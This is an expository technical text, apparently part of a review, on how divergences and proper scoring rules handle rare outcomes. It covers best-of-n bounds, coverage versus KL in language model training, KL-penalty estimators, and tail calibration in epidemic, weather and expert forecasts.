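Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. If there are no ties, its divergences from the reference don't depend on how the rewards are distributed. An answer's rank u among the reference's answers runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and is uniform under the reference. The best of n answers has a rank below u with probability uⁿ, so its rank has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Substituting this density into each divergence's formula gives the exact value, and Mroueh also derives these values as upper bounds for more general cases.

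| Divergence of best-of-n from the reference | Formula | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log n − (n − 1)/n | 3.6 |
| Rényi of order 2, policy over reference | log(n²/(2n − 1)) | 3.9 |
| Rényi of order ∞, policy over reference | log n | 4.6 |
| Chi-squared, policy over reference | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 49 |
| Forward KL | n − 1 − log n | 94 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) · (1 − 1/n) | 0.945 |
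| Squared Hellinger | 1 − 2√n/(n + 1) | 0.80 |

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the reverse KL formula, which many papers treat as exact, can overstate the divergence when the reference has only a few likely answers. If the reference gives two answers equally often, best-of-100 almost always picks the better one. Its KL is then about log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 3.6.

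The divergences of order 1, 2 and ∞ are unusually close together for best-of-n because it spreads its changes over many answers. Its density ratio to the reference never exceeds n. If one in a million of the reference's answers is catastrophic, at most about one in 10,000 of best-of-100's answers will be, even if the reward model ranks the catastrophic answers highest. Another policy with the same reverse KL of 3.6 nats could give catastrophic answers 31% of the time, so a developer can't distinguish the two policies by KL alone.

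The cap on density ratios also limits how far a heavy-tailed reward can rise. With the t⁻³ tail, best-of-100 raises the average reward from 1.5 to about 6.3. For the tails that Zhang and colleagues consider, the gain grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ), and they conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. Their conclusion holds for runaway proxy rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that quality improves. As n grows, the winning answer comes from further into the tail. If the error has a heavier tail than true quality, the theorem on selection suggests that the winner will increasingly be the answer with the largest error and the gain in quality will eventually disappear.

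## Simulations in which the truth is known

The guarantees so far assume exact probabilities. In practice, people estimate divergences and scores from finite samples, and a sample of size n usually contains no examples of an event with probability much smaller than 1/n. The resulting errors are easiest to measure when researchers choose the true distribution themselves, so most of the evidence here comes from simulations.

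### Events missing from the sample

Suppose a disaster has a probability of one in 10,000 and a forecast gives it zero probability. Forward KL is then infinite. An evaluator who knew both distributions could estimate it by averaging the log density ratio over observed outcomes, but there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 outcomes include no disaster. In that case the estimate is log 0.9999, or about −0.0001, which is close to the zero a perfect forecast would get. If the forecast instead gives the disaster a probability of one in a trillion, chi-squared with the forecast in the denominator is about 10,000, but its estimate from the same sample is also about −0.0001.

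A larger sample still leaves this problem for rarer events. An event with probability 3/n has about a 5% chance of never appearing in n outcomes, so 1,000 outcomes without a disaster can't rule out a disaster probability of 0.3%.

Forward KL can also be infinite for a fitted model. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coin that rarely lands heads. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, sets the estimated probability of heads to the observed share. If the true probability is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 flips include no heads, in which case the fitted probability is zero and forward KL is infinite. With 1,000 flips, the chance of seeing no heads falls to about one in 23,000, but even that small chance makes the expected forward KL infinite.

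If a coin lands heads on 1% of flips, a model that rules out heads has infinite forward KL, even though it is wrong about only that 1%. Language models normally avoid an infinite value because they give every token some probability. But a few answers to which the model gives extremely low probability can still dominate its forward KL.

### The coverage profile

Chen and colleagues propose a measure that is less sensitive to such answers. For outcomes y drawn from the true distribution p, the coverage profile of a model q is

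Cov_N = P(p(y)/q(y) ≥ N).

Forward KL is the mean of the log density ratio, while the coverage profile Cov_N is its tail probability, or how often the model underestimates an outcome's probability by a factor of N or more. If the coin's fitted probability of heads is zero, Cov_N is 1% for every N above 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, Cov_N for the fitted coin is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/n for every N ≥ 2. This holds because heads are either common enough for their probability to be estimated to within a factor of two, or so rare that missing them affects few flips.

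A small forward KL guarantees good coverage. As an earlier section showed, an outcome with density ratio t adds p · (log t − 1 + 1/t) to forward KL. The expression in brackets rises with t, and no outcome's contribution is negative, so

Cov_N ≤ KL(p‖q) / (log N − 1 + 1/N).

For the forecast that gave 0.01% to a disaster with a true probability of 1%, forward KL was 0.0362. The upper bound on Cov_100 is 1.001%, and the actual value is 1%.

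The threshold N matters because it is roughly the number of attempts a model needs. If a checker can recognize correct answers, best-of-N succeeds whenever one of the N attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues prove that 2M · log(1/ε) attempts bring the model's success rate to within Cov_M + ε of the success rate of the distribution it is meant to cover, as long as Cov_M is at most ½. With M = 100 and ε = 1%, that is 921 attempts. They also prove that for any N, there is a task on which best-of-N falls short of that distribution's success rate by at least half of Cov_2N.

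Forward KL alone gives a much more pessimistic forecast. Combining the two results suggests that reducing the shortfall to ε takes about exp(KL/ε) attempts. For a forward KL of 5 nats and a shortfall of 10%, that is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. KL adds up over tokens, so the forecast is even more pessimistic for longer answers.

The paper's main theorem shows why coverage can be much better than this. If a model gives a training answer at most 1/N of its true probability, the model's log-likelihood on that answer is at least log N lower than the true distribution's. A model with many such answers is therefore unlikely to have the highest likelihood. The resulting bound on Cov_N does not depend explicitly on answer length, and part of it shrinks in proportion to 1/log N. By contrast, forward KL can grow in proportion to length for a simple class of language models.

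The theorem assumes that the class of models includes the truth and that training finds the model with the highest likelihood. Chen and colleagues show that plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each example, can leave coverage failures that grow with answer length. Rescaling the gradients to limit their size removes the dependence on length in the simplified models they study.

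### When KL improves and coverage gets worse

Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph had a start node, eight layers of four nodes, and a target. In six layers, only one node led onward. In each of the other two, one odd-numbered node and one even-numbered node led onward, so four paths reached the target, but only one counted as correct. In 90% of the fine-tuning problems, the correct path went through the node whose parity matched that of the layer's number. In the other 10%, it went through the node of opposite parity. A clue in each graph indicated which rule applied, but it was too complicated for the models to learn during fine-tuning.

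Forward KL fell throughout fine-tuning. Coverage improved at first and then got worse, as the model increasingly favoured the common rule. The two measures predicted success about equally well when the model had a few attempts, but coverage predicted it better when the model had many.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. The table compares two models that cannot distinguish the kinds of problem and that apply one of the two rules at random.

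| | Chooses each rule half the time | Chooses the common rule 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Cov_5 | 0 | 10% |
| Success with one attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Success with ten attempts | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The model with the lower KL is better with one attempt and worse with ten. But its loss of coverage is limited, because it still follows the rare rule 10% of the time and so would solve more than 99% of the rare problems with 50 attempts.

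The researchers designed this task to create a conflict between KL and coverage, so it doesn't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary training. They do cite work by Feng Chen and colleagues, who found that a language model's success with many attempts can fall as its cross-entropy improves. (Cross-entropy is forward KL plus the entropy of the true distribution, so the two rank models identically.)

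Another experiment varied the length of the path. About 5% of the problems followed a rule that the model could not learn from the available data, and required a choice between two nodes in half of the layers. If the model guesses, each such choice adds log 2 to a problem's forward KL. These problems would then contribute 0.14 nats to the average with 8 layers and 0.42 with 24, although their share stays at 5%. Consistent with this, forward KL at the end of training grew in proportion to length, while coverage did not change.

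Selecting a model by cross-entropy can also favor one that does badly on rare cases. Suppose two answers are equally likely on every prompt, and 0.1% of prompts are of a rare kind. Model A assigns the answers probabilities of 45% and 55% on common prompts and the correct probabilities on rare ones. Model B assigns the correct probabilities on common prompts, but on rare ones it assigns one answer a probability of only 1 in 2,000. Forward KL is 0.0050 for A and 0.0031 for B, so selecting by cross-entropy favors B, although A never underestimates an answer's probability by more than 11%.

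Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament instead. For each pair of candidates, it measures the share of validation answers to which the rival gives at least N times the candidate's probability. The candidate whose largest share is smallest wins. With N = 100, B's share against A is 0.05% and A's share against B is zero, so A wins. In the graph task, the tournament selected training checkpoints that did better, when given many attempts, than the checkpoint with the lowest KL. But the rare cases still have to appear in the validation data, and here only one answer in 2,000 reveals B's flaw.

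The tournament is useful because nobody can calculate forward KL or coverage without the true probabilities, which are unknown for ordinary text. Distillation is an exception, because the model learns from a teacher whose probabilities are available. The coverage profile can also be too pessimistic. It counts exact sequences of tokens, so a model that reaches the right answer by different reasoning may appear to have poor coverage.

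### Estimating the penalty during training

In reinforcement learning, developers do know both distributions, but calculating reverse KL exactly is expensive. Zhang and Ba put the vocabulary of modern language models at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, and an exact calculation needs the probability of every token at every position. Many developers instead estimate the penalty from the sampled token alone. If v is the reference's probability for that token divided by the policy's, the common estimators are

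- k1 = −log v,
- k2 = ½(log v)²,
- k3 = v − 1 − log v.

k1 and k3 equal reverse KL when averaged over the policy's samples, but k2 generally does not. The three differ much more on individual samples. The table covers three cases, each with two possible outcomes. In the close case, the policy raises a token's probability from 50% to 51%. In the dropped case, it lowers a token's probability from 10% to one in a million. In the catastrophe case, it raises the probability of a catastrophic outcome from one in a million to 1.2%.

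| Case and sample | Exact reverse KL | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, 51% of samples | 0.00020 | 0.0198 | 0.00020 | 0.00019 |
| Close, 49% of samples | 0.00020 | −0.0202 | 0.00020 | 0.00021 |
| Dropped, nearly all samples | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.0056 | 0.0054 |
| Dropped, one sample in a million | 0.105 | −11.5 | 66 | 100,000 |
| Catastrophe, 98.8% of samples | 0.10 | −0.012 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
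| Catastrophe, 1.2% of samples | 0.10 | 9.4 | 44 | 8.4 |

In the close case, k3 gives nearly the right value on every sample, whereas k1 gives values about 100 times too large that mostly cancel out. When the policy has almost stopped using a token that is likely under the reference, k3 is far worse than k1. Nearly every sample of k3 is about 20 times too low, and one in a million is 100,000. Its standard deviation is about 100, compared with 0.012 for k1, so estimating the penalty to within 0.01 with k3 would take about 100 million samples. The high variance comes from the term v, whose variance under the policy is the chi-squared divergence with the policy in the denominator.

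Neither k1 nor k3 solves the catastrophe case. A batch of 50 samples has a 55% chance of containing no catastrophe. Both estimates are then close to zero or slightly negative, although the true penalty is 0.10.

k3 has the correct average value, but differentiating it gives the gradient of forward KL on average. Differentiating k1 gives an average gradient of zero, so it doesn't regularize the policy, while differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient for reverse KL. Zhang and Ba's correction factor, which equals one but has a nonzero gradient, corrects the gradients of both k1 and k3.

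Their top-k method also reduces the variance. For reverse KL, it computes the exact contribution of the policy's k most likely tokens. It then draws one token from the rest, computes its log ratio, and multiplies that by the total probability of the tokens outside the top k. A further term has a value of zero but corrects the gradient. The estimate is unbiased for any k. It is a single-sample estimate at k = 0 and becomes exact when k covers the whole vocabulary. For forward KL, the method takes the top k from the reference instead, so it would count the dropped token exactly.

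Zhang and Ba trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine. Its average score on seven datasets was 34.8% with k3 and 42.3% with top-k forward KL. Since k3 already follows the gradient of forward KL, the improvement probably came mostly from lower variance. Leaving out the sampled token at k = 32 gave almost the same score, 42.2%. In a synthetic test, leaving it out reduced the error for small samples, but the unbiased version had a lower error once the sample was large enough.

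These scores don't show that the remaining tokens are safe to ignore. If the policy has raised the probability of a token outside the top 32 from one in a billion to one in a thousand, that token contributes 0.0138 to reverse KL, which the truncated version leaves out. If all the tokens outside the top 32 have a total probability of 1%, the full version draws this token 10% of the time and adds 0.138 when it does, so the average is right but most samples still miss the change.

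### Ranking forecasters with limited data

Proper scores rank the true probability first on average, but a worse forecast can score better on a finite record, and this happens more often with some scores than with others. Suppose again that a disaster has a true probability of 1%, and that one forecast correctly gives 1% while another gives 0.01%. If 300 outcomes include one disaster, the correct forecast has the better log score by a total of 1.6 nats, but the 0.01% forecast has the better Brier score. With no disasters, the 0.01% forecast does better on both scores, and with two or more, the correct forecast does. Over many such records, the 0.01% forecast has the better log score 5% of the time and the better Brier score 20% of the time.

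Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, found a similar difference for continuous forecasts. In their simulation, the truth was either a normal distribution or a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed towards high values. For each forecast, they fitted normal, Gumbel, log-normal and t-distributions to 300 training values, and compared these with the true distribution. With a million forecasts, the log score, the CRPS and the absolute error all agreed on the ranking. With 1,000, only the log score gave that ranking. When the truth was Gumbel, the CRPS and absolute error ranked the true distribution third, behind the fitted Gumbel and t-distributions.

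The log score did better because it penalizes outliers heavily and so reveals differences in shape. But this was one set of simulations, and the researchers pooled ten runs because results varied with the random seed. Even with a million forecasts, many differences in score were not statistically significant. The researchers recommend using several scores and reporting confidence intervals.

Forecasting several quantities at once makes errors harder to detect. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) measured the statistical power of five scores, meaning the chance that a test using the score detects a wrong forecast. They created 19 kinds of error and adjusted the size of each so that the log score would detect it 80% of the time with 30 observations and a 5% false-alarm rate. The other four scores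 were the CRPS averaged over the variables, the energy score (which extends the CRPS to several variables), the variogram score (which compares differences between pairs of variables), and the Dawid–Sebastiani score (which uses only means and covariances).

The CRPS and energy score could match the log score at detecting a wrong mean, but only with up to 32 variables and at least 1,024 samples from the forecast. With fewer samples than variables, their power fell below 20%. The energy and variogram scores needed hundreds or thousands of observations to detect missing correlations as well as the log score did. When the forecast missed the skewness of the true distribution, the CRPS reached about 20% power at best, and the energy score did no better than chance.

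A forecast that omits correlations can understate the risk of a disaster. If each of two power plants fails on 1% of days, both fail on 0.01% of days if the failures are independent, but on 1% if they always coincide. The averaged CRPS can't distinguish these forecasts because it scores each plant separately.

Marcotte and colleagues tested this in a more realistic setting. They fitted a model to data from solar power plants, treated the model as the truth, and introduced three errors. They also calculated how much profit an operator would lose by relying on each wrong forecast. The log score detected all three errors 100% of the time.

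| Error in the forecast | Lost profit | CRPS power | Energy score power | Variogram power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.05 added to all values | 5.1% | 100% | 19% | 5% |

The energy score and variogram did not detect the most serious error. Marcotte and colleagues warn that published comparisons often use only 5 to 57 test periods with hundreds or thousands of variables. Evaluators typically use seven of the 5,790 time points in one popular electricity dataset.

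The comparison favours the log score because the errors were sized to suit it and because one of the two competing forecasts was always the truth, the case in which the likelihood gives the most powerful test. The log score also needs a likelihood, which many forecasting models can't calculate.

### Small batches and Wasserstein distance

Errors from small batches of data don't average out under the Wasserstein distance, though training usually assumes they do. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* demonstrates this with a coin. If the model gives heads a probability θ and the share of heads in a batch is s, the Wasserstein distance is |s − θ|. Its average over many batches is smallest when θ is the median of s, not the mean. If the true probability of heads is 1%, most batches of up to 68 flips contain no heads. The median is then zero, so training favours a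 model that gives heads a probability of zero, however many batches are used.

Larger batches fix the problem for this coin but not for rarer events. The paper proves that for every batch size, some pair of coins has an average gradient that is off by at least 0.27, when the true gradient is 1 or −1.

For the same coin, the Cramér distance is (s − θ)². If the true probability is p, its average over batches is

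(p − θ)² + Var(s).

The variance doesn't depend on θ, so the best θ is p for any batch size. The same argument works at every threshold of a continuous distribution. The paper proves that among distances that average |F − G| raised to some power, only the square has unbiased gradients. In a test on real data, a neural network predicted the year of a song's release. Training it with the Cramér distance gave the lowest error, even when the researchers measured the error in Wasserstein distance.

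The Cramér distance penalizes missing rare outcomes even less than Wasserstein does, so the paper's claim that it is strictly superior to Wasserstein for machine learning is too strong if rare outcomes matter. The Cramér distance's unbiased gradient points towards the right probability, but it is very weak.

### Fitting a model that cannot be right

More data doesn't help if no available model matches the truth. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018) point out in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* that standard Bayesian inference then favors the model with the lowest forward KL from the truth. Because forward KL is so sensitive to the tails, that model can describe ordinary outcomes poorly.

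Suppose 99% of measurements come from a standard normal distribution and 1% cluster around 20. The normal distribution with the lowest forward KL has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 2.2. It puts 35% of outcomes between −1 and 1, when the true share is 68%. It also underestimates the tail, giving values above 10 a probability of about five in a million when the true probability is one in a hundred.

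A normal distribution close to the standard one minimizes the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0.005 for the standard normal and 0.14 for the forward KL fit. Under forward KL, the penalty for ignoring the outliers would be about 2 nats.

To fit a model by Hellinger distance, statisticians first have to estimate the density of the data, which is difficult with many variables. The density power divergence avoids this step. For a model density f and an observation y, the loss is

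∫f^(1+a) / (1 + a) − f(y)^a / a,

where a > 0 controls robustness. An outlier makes f(y) almost zero, so moving it further away hardly changes the loss. As a approaches zero, the divergence approaches forward KL, and at a = 1 it is half the divergence of the quadratic score.

Jewson and colleagues build such losses into Bayesian inference by multiplying the prior by exp(−w · total loss). This is the usual Bayesian update when the loss is the log score and w = 1. For other losses, the analyst has to choose w, which determines how quickly the data outweigh the prior. Earlier Bayesian versions relied on different divergences agreeing when the model is correct, which doesn't justify using them when it is wrong. Jewson and colleagues instead treat the divergence as a subjective choice that should reflect how people will use the model. Hellinger gives the more useful fit if the cluster around 20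 comes from a faulty sensor, but if the cluster consists of real floods, the fitted model describes ordinary days well and leaves out the floods.

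## Evidence from real forecasts

The true distribution behind an epidemic or storm is unknown, so analysts compare average scores instead of divergences, and check whether extreme events happen as often as forecast. Switching scoring rules has changed how forecasters rank in several fields, though the top-ranked forecasters have often stayed the same.

### Covid-19 deaths and retail sales

During the pandemic, dozens of teams sent weekly forecasts of deaths in each US state to the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used to inform policy. Buchweitz and colleagues rescored the forecasts made between April 2020 and March 2023 for one to four weeks ahead. They ranked ten forecasters that had done best in an earlier evaluation.

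| Forecaster | Rank under log score | Rank under CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 1 | 1 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 2 | 4 |
| Karlen-pypm | 3 | 3 |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | 4 | 8 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 5 | 7 |
| SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete | 6 | 2 |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 7 | 9 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 8 | 5 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 9 | 6 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 10 | 10 |

The hub's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, came first under both scores. Seven of the other nine changed rank between the two, two of them by four places.

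The log score tends to penalize narrow forecasts more and the CRPS wide ones, and the changes in rank mostly follow this pattern. The four forecasters with the widest distributions ranked an average of 2 places higher under the log score than under the CRPS. The four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under the CRPS. The link is loose, however, since two of those four didn't move and one forecaster outside that group rose three places.

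Buchweitz and colleagues ranked the forecasters separately for every state, date and horizon, then averaged the ranks. This makes the log score less sensitive to the tails, because a catastrophic miss can do no more than put a forecaster last on one occasion, whereas it could dominate an average of the scores themselves.

The other choice is what tail shape to assume beyond the forecasters' most extreme quantiles. Teams submitted only 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, but computing the log score requires a density. Buchweitz and colleagues filled in the tails with exponential distributions fitted to the two outermost quantiles on each side. Suppose a team's 97.5% and 99% quantiles are 200 and 220 deaths, and 600 people die. The log score is then about 25 nats with an exponential tail but 18 with a power-law tail through the same two quantiles. Because the teams didn't specify their tails, the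 ranking is better evidence about the spread of their forecasts than about the far tails.

In the M5 Uncertainty Competition, nearly 900 teams forecast nine quantiles of future retail sales for many products, and the organizers published the forecasts of the best 50. When Buchweitz and colleagues ranked the top teams, those with wider forecasts again did better under the log score, and those with narrower forecasts did better under the CRPS. The organizers had chosen the 50 with a version of the quantile loss, which is closely related to the CRPS, so the comparison may be missing teams that would have done well only under the log score.

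Buchweitz and colleagues also examined 30 climate models, each with 195 simulated monthly maximum temperatures at 3,055 grid points. They shifted each simulated distribution to match the observed mean and then inverted its error in spread, so that a distribution twice as wide as the observed one became half as wide. The inversion lowered the average CRPS divergence for all 30 models where the simulations had been too wide, and the average forward KL for all 30 where they had been too narrow. In effect, a climate scientist choosing between equal and opposite errors in spread would pick the narrow model using CRPS and the wide model using forward KL.

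### Epidemic forecasting and the infinite score

Epidemiologists used the log score for years before the COVID-19 pandemic. In FluSight, a US flu forecasting challenge, teams assigned probabilities to ranges of flu activity. A team that gave zero probability to the range that occurred would have received an infinite penalty, so the organizers capped the penalty at 10. Bracher, Ray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2021) that the capped score is no longer proper.

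The cap gives forecasters a reason to assign zero probability to rare outcomes. Suppose a range has a true probability r. A forecaster who gives it zero receives a penalty of 10 if it occurs, but can spread the freed probability over the other ranges and score slightly better otherwise. This improves the expected score whenever r is below e⁻⁹, or about one in 8,100.

Until the 2018–19 season, FluSight used a more lenient version that added up the probabilities of the observed range and its neighbours, which is also improper. If three adjacent ranges are equally likely and the tolerance is one range either way, an honest forecaster has an average penalty of 0.27, while one who puts all the probability on the middle range always gets a perfect score.

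Covid-19 made ranges impractical, because death counts varied so much between places and weeks that no single set of ranges suited them all. The Forecast Hub asked for quantiles instead and adopted the weighted interval score, which closely approximates the CRPS. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) · (distance from the outcome to the interval, if it falls outside).

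The weighted version multiplies each interval's score by α/2, adds half the absolute error of the median, and divides the sum by the number of intervals plus one half. For the 98% interval, α is 0.02, so the penalty for an outcome outside it is 100 per unit of distance before weighting and 1 after. When the outcome is outside every interval, each additional death of error adds one to the total score, as it would to the absolute error.

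Bracher and colleagues illustrate the consequences of tail sensitivity with two forecasts of demand for hospital beds. One has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If 190 patients arrive, the wider forecast gets the better log score because it gave that outcome a probability of about 1 in 12,000, compared with 1 in 16,000 for the narrower one. The narrower forecast gets the better (lower) weighted interval score, 88 against 104, because its quantiles are closer to 190. Bracher and colleagues consider the narrower forecast more useful, since a planner who prepared for its 95% quantile would have had 128 beds instead of 118. But either planner would have been at least 62 beds short, and both forecasts gave the outcome almost no chance of happening.

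In a comparison of 26 flu models from the 2016–17 season, the same three models ranked highest under every score tested. Two others had comparatively good interval scores and CRPS but exceptionally poor log scores, even with the cap at 10, because their central forecasts were fairly accurate but their tails were too light.

Bracher and colleagues recommend the weighted interval score for Covid-19. With forecasts for more than 50 states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see about one outcome a week fall outside its 98% intervals. The log score for that outcome would depend on the tail the analyst had assumed, and could greatly affect the average. They accept that the log score may be more appropriate when a single misguided forecast has severe consequences. Teams would then have to submit their tails as well as their quantiles, which they may be uncomfortable doing.

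### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail separately, by asking how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t and how far they exceed it.

The occurrence ratio is the number of outcomes above a threshold t divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. If the daily probabilities of more than 15 mm of rain add up to 20, but 40 days have that much rain, the ratio is 2, and the forecaster expected half as many days of heavy rain as occurred.

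The severity check uses only the days when the outcome y exceeds t. For each one, it calculates

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the share of the forecast's own probability above t that lies between t and y. If a forecast gives a 1% chance of more than 15 mm and a 0.2% chance of more than 25 mm, and 25 mm falls, the value is 0.8. With correct forecasts, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The severity ratio at u is the proportion of them that are at most u, so it should equal u. If most of the values are close to 1, the forecast tail is too light. A forecast is tail calibrated if both conditions hold as t approaches the highest possible outcome.

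Selecting days by their outcome usually rewards forecasts that exaggerate the risk of extremes, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. This test avoids the problem because a correct forecast still gives evenly spread values on the selected days, and exaggerating the risk of exceeding the threshold lowers the occurrence ratio.

Neither condition is enough on its own. A forecaster who halves every probability above the threshold has the right severity but an occurrence ratio of 2. Another forecaster who issues the right number of storm forecasts, but on random days, has an occurrence ratio of 1. Many of the most extreme outcomes then come on days with a calm forecast and fall far out in its tail. Allen and colleagues prove that an example like this fails the severity condition completely.

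Tail calibration doesn't measure how informative a forecast is. Someone who issues the correct long-run distribution of rainfall every day is tail calibrated but gives no warning of any particular storm. Tail calibration also doesn't rank two forecasters who both fail to achieve it.

Allen and colleagues applied these checks to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The raw forecasts came from 51 runs of a weather model with slightly different starting conditions. Two statistical corrections turned the mean and spread of these runs into full distributions, one logistic (bell-shaped) and the other generalized extreme value (designed for extremes). The researchers fitted both corrections by minimizing the CRPS on 20 years of past forecasts.

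The raw forecasts were too narrow, and their calibration got worse at higher thresholds. Both corrections gave forecasts that looked reliable on the standard checks. Above 10 and 15 mm, however, the logistic forecasts were badly miscalibrated because their tails were too light, while the extreme value forecasts were close to tail calibrated. The CRPS was still about 1% better for the logistic forecasts, so an evaluator choosing by CRPS alone would have picked the version that understated the risk of heavy rain.

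At the 5% level, the extreme value forecasts failed the tests of severity at thresholds of 5 and 10 mm and of occurrence at 15 mm. These tests assume independent observations, but neighbouring stations often get rain from the same weather system, so the results probably overstate the evidence against the forecasts. The highest threshold, 15 mm, was only about the 99.5th percentile of rainfall, so the tests can't establish that the same tail is right for a once-in-a-century flood.

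### Training for the tail

If a score changes little when a forecast's tail is wrong, training a model on that score does little to correct the tail. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the training objective would improve tail forecasts. They forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 UK weather stations, training on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and testing on the following 15 months. They counted speeds above 12.5 metres per second, about the top 2.5%, as extreme.

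The researchers trained three kinds of model on the CRPS. The simplest made the mean and spread of a truncated normal distribution depend linearly on the weather model's output. The next replaced the linear formulas with a neural network. The most flexible was a generative network that produced samples without assuming any particular distribution. All three had good overall calibration, but none was reliably calibrated in the tail. Even with the generative network's flexibility, all 100 trained copies were miscalibrated for extreme winds.

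The 100 copies of the other neural network differed only in the randomness of training and had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others were severely miscalibrated there. A developer who trained one copy and checked its CRPS would not know which kind they had.

Wessel and colleagues then added one of two terms to the CRPS. The first was a direct penalty on tail miscalibration, which multiplies the sorted severity values by the occurrence ratio and measures how far the results are from evenly spread. The second was the threshold-weighted CRPS, which here gave thresholds above 12.5 metres per second six times the weight of the rest. The table shows the percentage improvement over training on the CRPS alone, and negative numbers mean the result got worse.

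| Model | Added term | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | −4.8 | −187 | +65 |
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | −0.1 | −14 | +45 |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −0.1 | −16 | +2 |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | −0.1 | +10 | +49 |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −1.0 | −42 | +57 |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | −0.2 | +1 | +49 |

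The weighted CRPS removed nearly half of the tail error in every model with almost no loss of accuracy. The direct penalty reduced tail error further in two of the models but worsened their overall calibration. The figure of −187% exaggerates the deterioration because the linear model started with very little overall error. In absolute terms, its tail error fell by more than its overall calibration error rose.

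The direct penalty on tail miscalibration improved the neural network's average tail calibration by only 2%. It helped the copies of the network with the worst tails and slightly harmed some that were already good, which made the copies more alike. The table compares the two terms at the same strength setting, but they are on different scales, so they don't necessarily put equal pressure on the tail.

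Two other results support checking occurrence and severity together. A penalty on overall miscalibration made tail calibration 10% worse in the linear model and 59% worse in the neural network, but 33% better in the generative network. A penalty on severity alone made the severity values more even but made every other measure much worse, because the model no longer had to get the frequency of extremes right.

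The researchers wanted to test higher thresholds but had too little data. A wind of 12.5 metres per second is only a strong breeze, so the experiment shows only that a different objective can improve forecasts in the moderate tail. Forecasts of destructive storms would improve only if the error has the same cause at higher wind speeds.

### Expert estimates

Engineers and risk analysts often ask experts to estimate quantities for which there is little data. In one established method, the classical model, experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each quantity, and sometimes two other quantiles. Analysts test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who are well calibrated and informative.

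*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) compared five measures of calibration on 6,864 estimates by 530 experts in 49 studies. The standard measure, a chi-square test, counts how many answers fall in each interval between quantiles. The other four also use an answer's position within its interval, so the analyst has to assume a distribution between and beyond the expert's quantiles. The researchers tried a piecewise uniform distribution, which is flat between quantiles, and a smooth one called the metalog. The table gives the share of experts each measure would not reject as miscalibrated at the 5% level.

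| Measure | Piecewise uniform | Metalog |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 27% | 27% |
| Version of the CRPS | 32% | 18% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 58% | 49% |
| Cramér–von Mises | 62% | 48% |
| Anderson–Darling | 46% | 17% |

The Anderson–Darling test gives extra weight to the tails, and its result depends most on which distribution analysts assume. Under the piecewise uniform assumption, analysts extend every expert's tails to just beyond the range of the group's estimates. An overconfident expert in a cautious group therefore gets wide tails, and an answer outside that expert's own range looks less surprising than it should. The metalog distribution instead takes the tails from the expert's own quantiles. As with the Covid-19 forecasts, a tail-sensitive measure partly reflects tails the forecaster never stated.

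More experts passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests than any other test because these two are less sensitive to misses in the tails. Overconfidence, which produces such misses, was the most common problem in these studies.

The version of the CRPS had a different flaw. To combine quantities measured in different units, it replaces each answer with its quantile v under the expert's distribution and then compares v with a uniform distribution. The resulting penalty is

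(v³ + (1 − v)³)/3.

The penalty is smallest at v = ½, where it is 1/12. An expert who gives absurdly wide intervals around a sensible median will have almost every answer near v = ½, so their penalty will be close to 1/12, while a perfectly calibrated expert averages 1/6. The ordinary CRPS penalizes wide intervals because it measures distance in the units of the quantity, but rescaling removes that part of the penalty. Rongen and colleagues conclude that the rescaled version rewards underconfidence and is not proper, and they advise against using it. The result shows that a routine adjustment can make a proper score improper, but it doesn't count against the ordinary CRPS.

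The choice of measure also affected which experts received the most weight. When the researchers chose experts to maximize the combined forecast's performance on the chi-square measure, that measure averaged 0.55, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 when they chose experts with one of the other measures, under the piecewise uniform assumption. Weighting experts by performance gave better calibration than weighting them equally on every measure except the version of the CRPS. However, this test used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours performance weighting.

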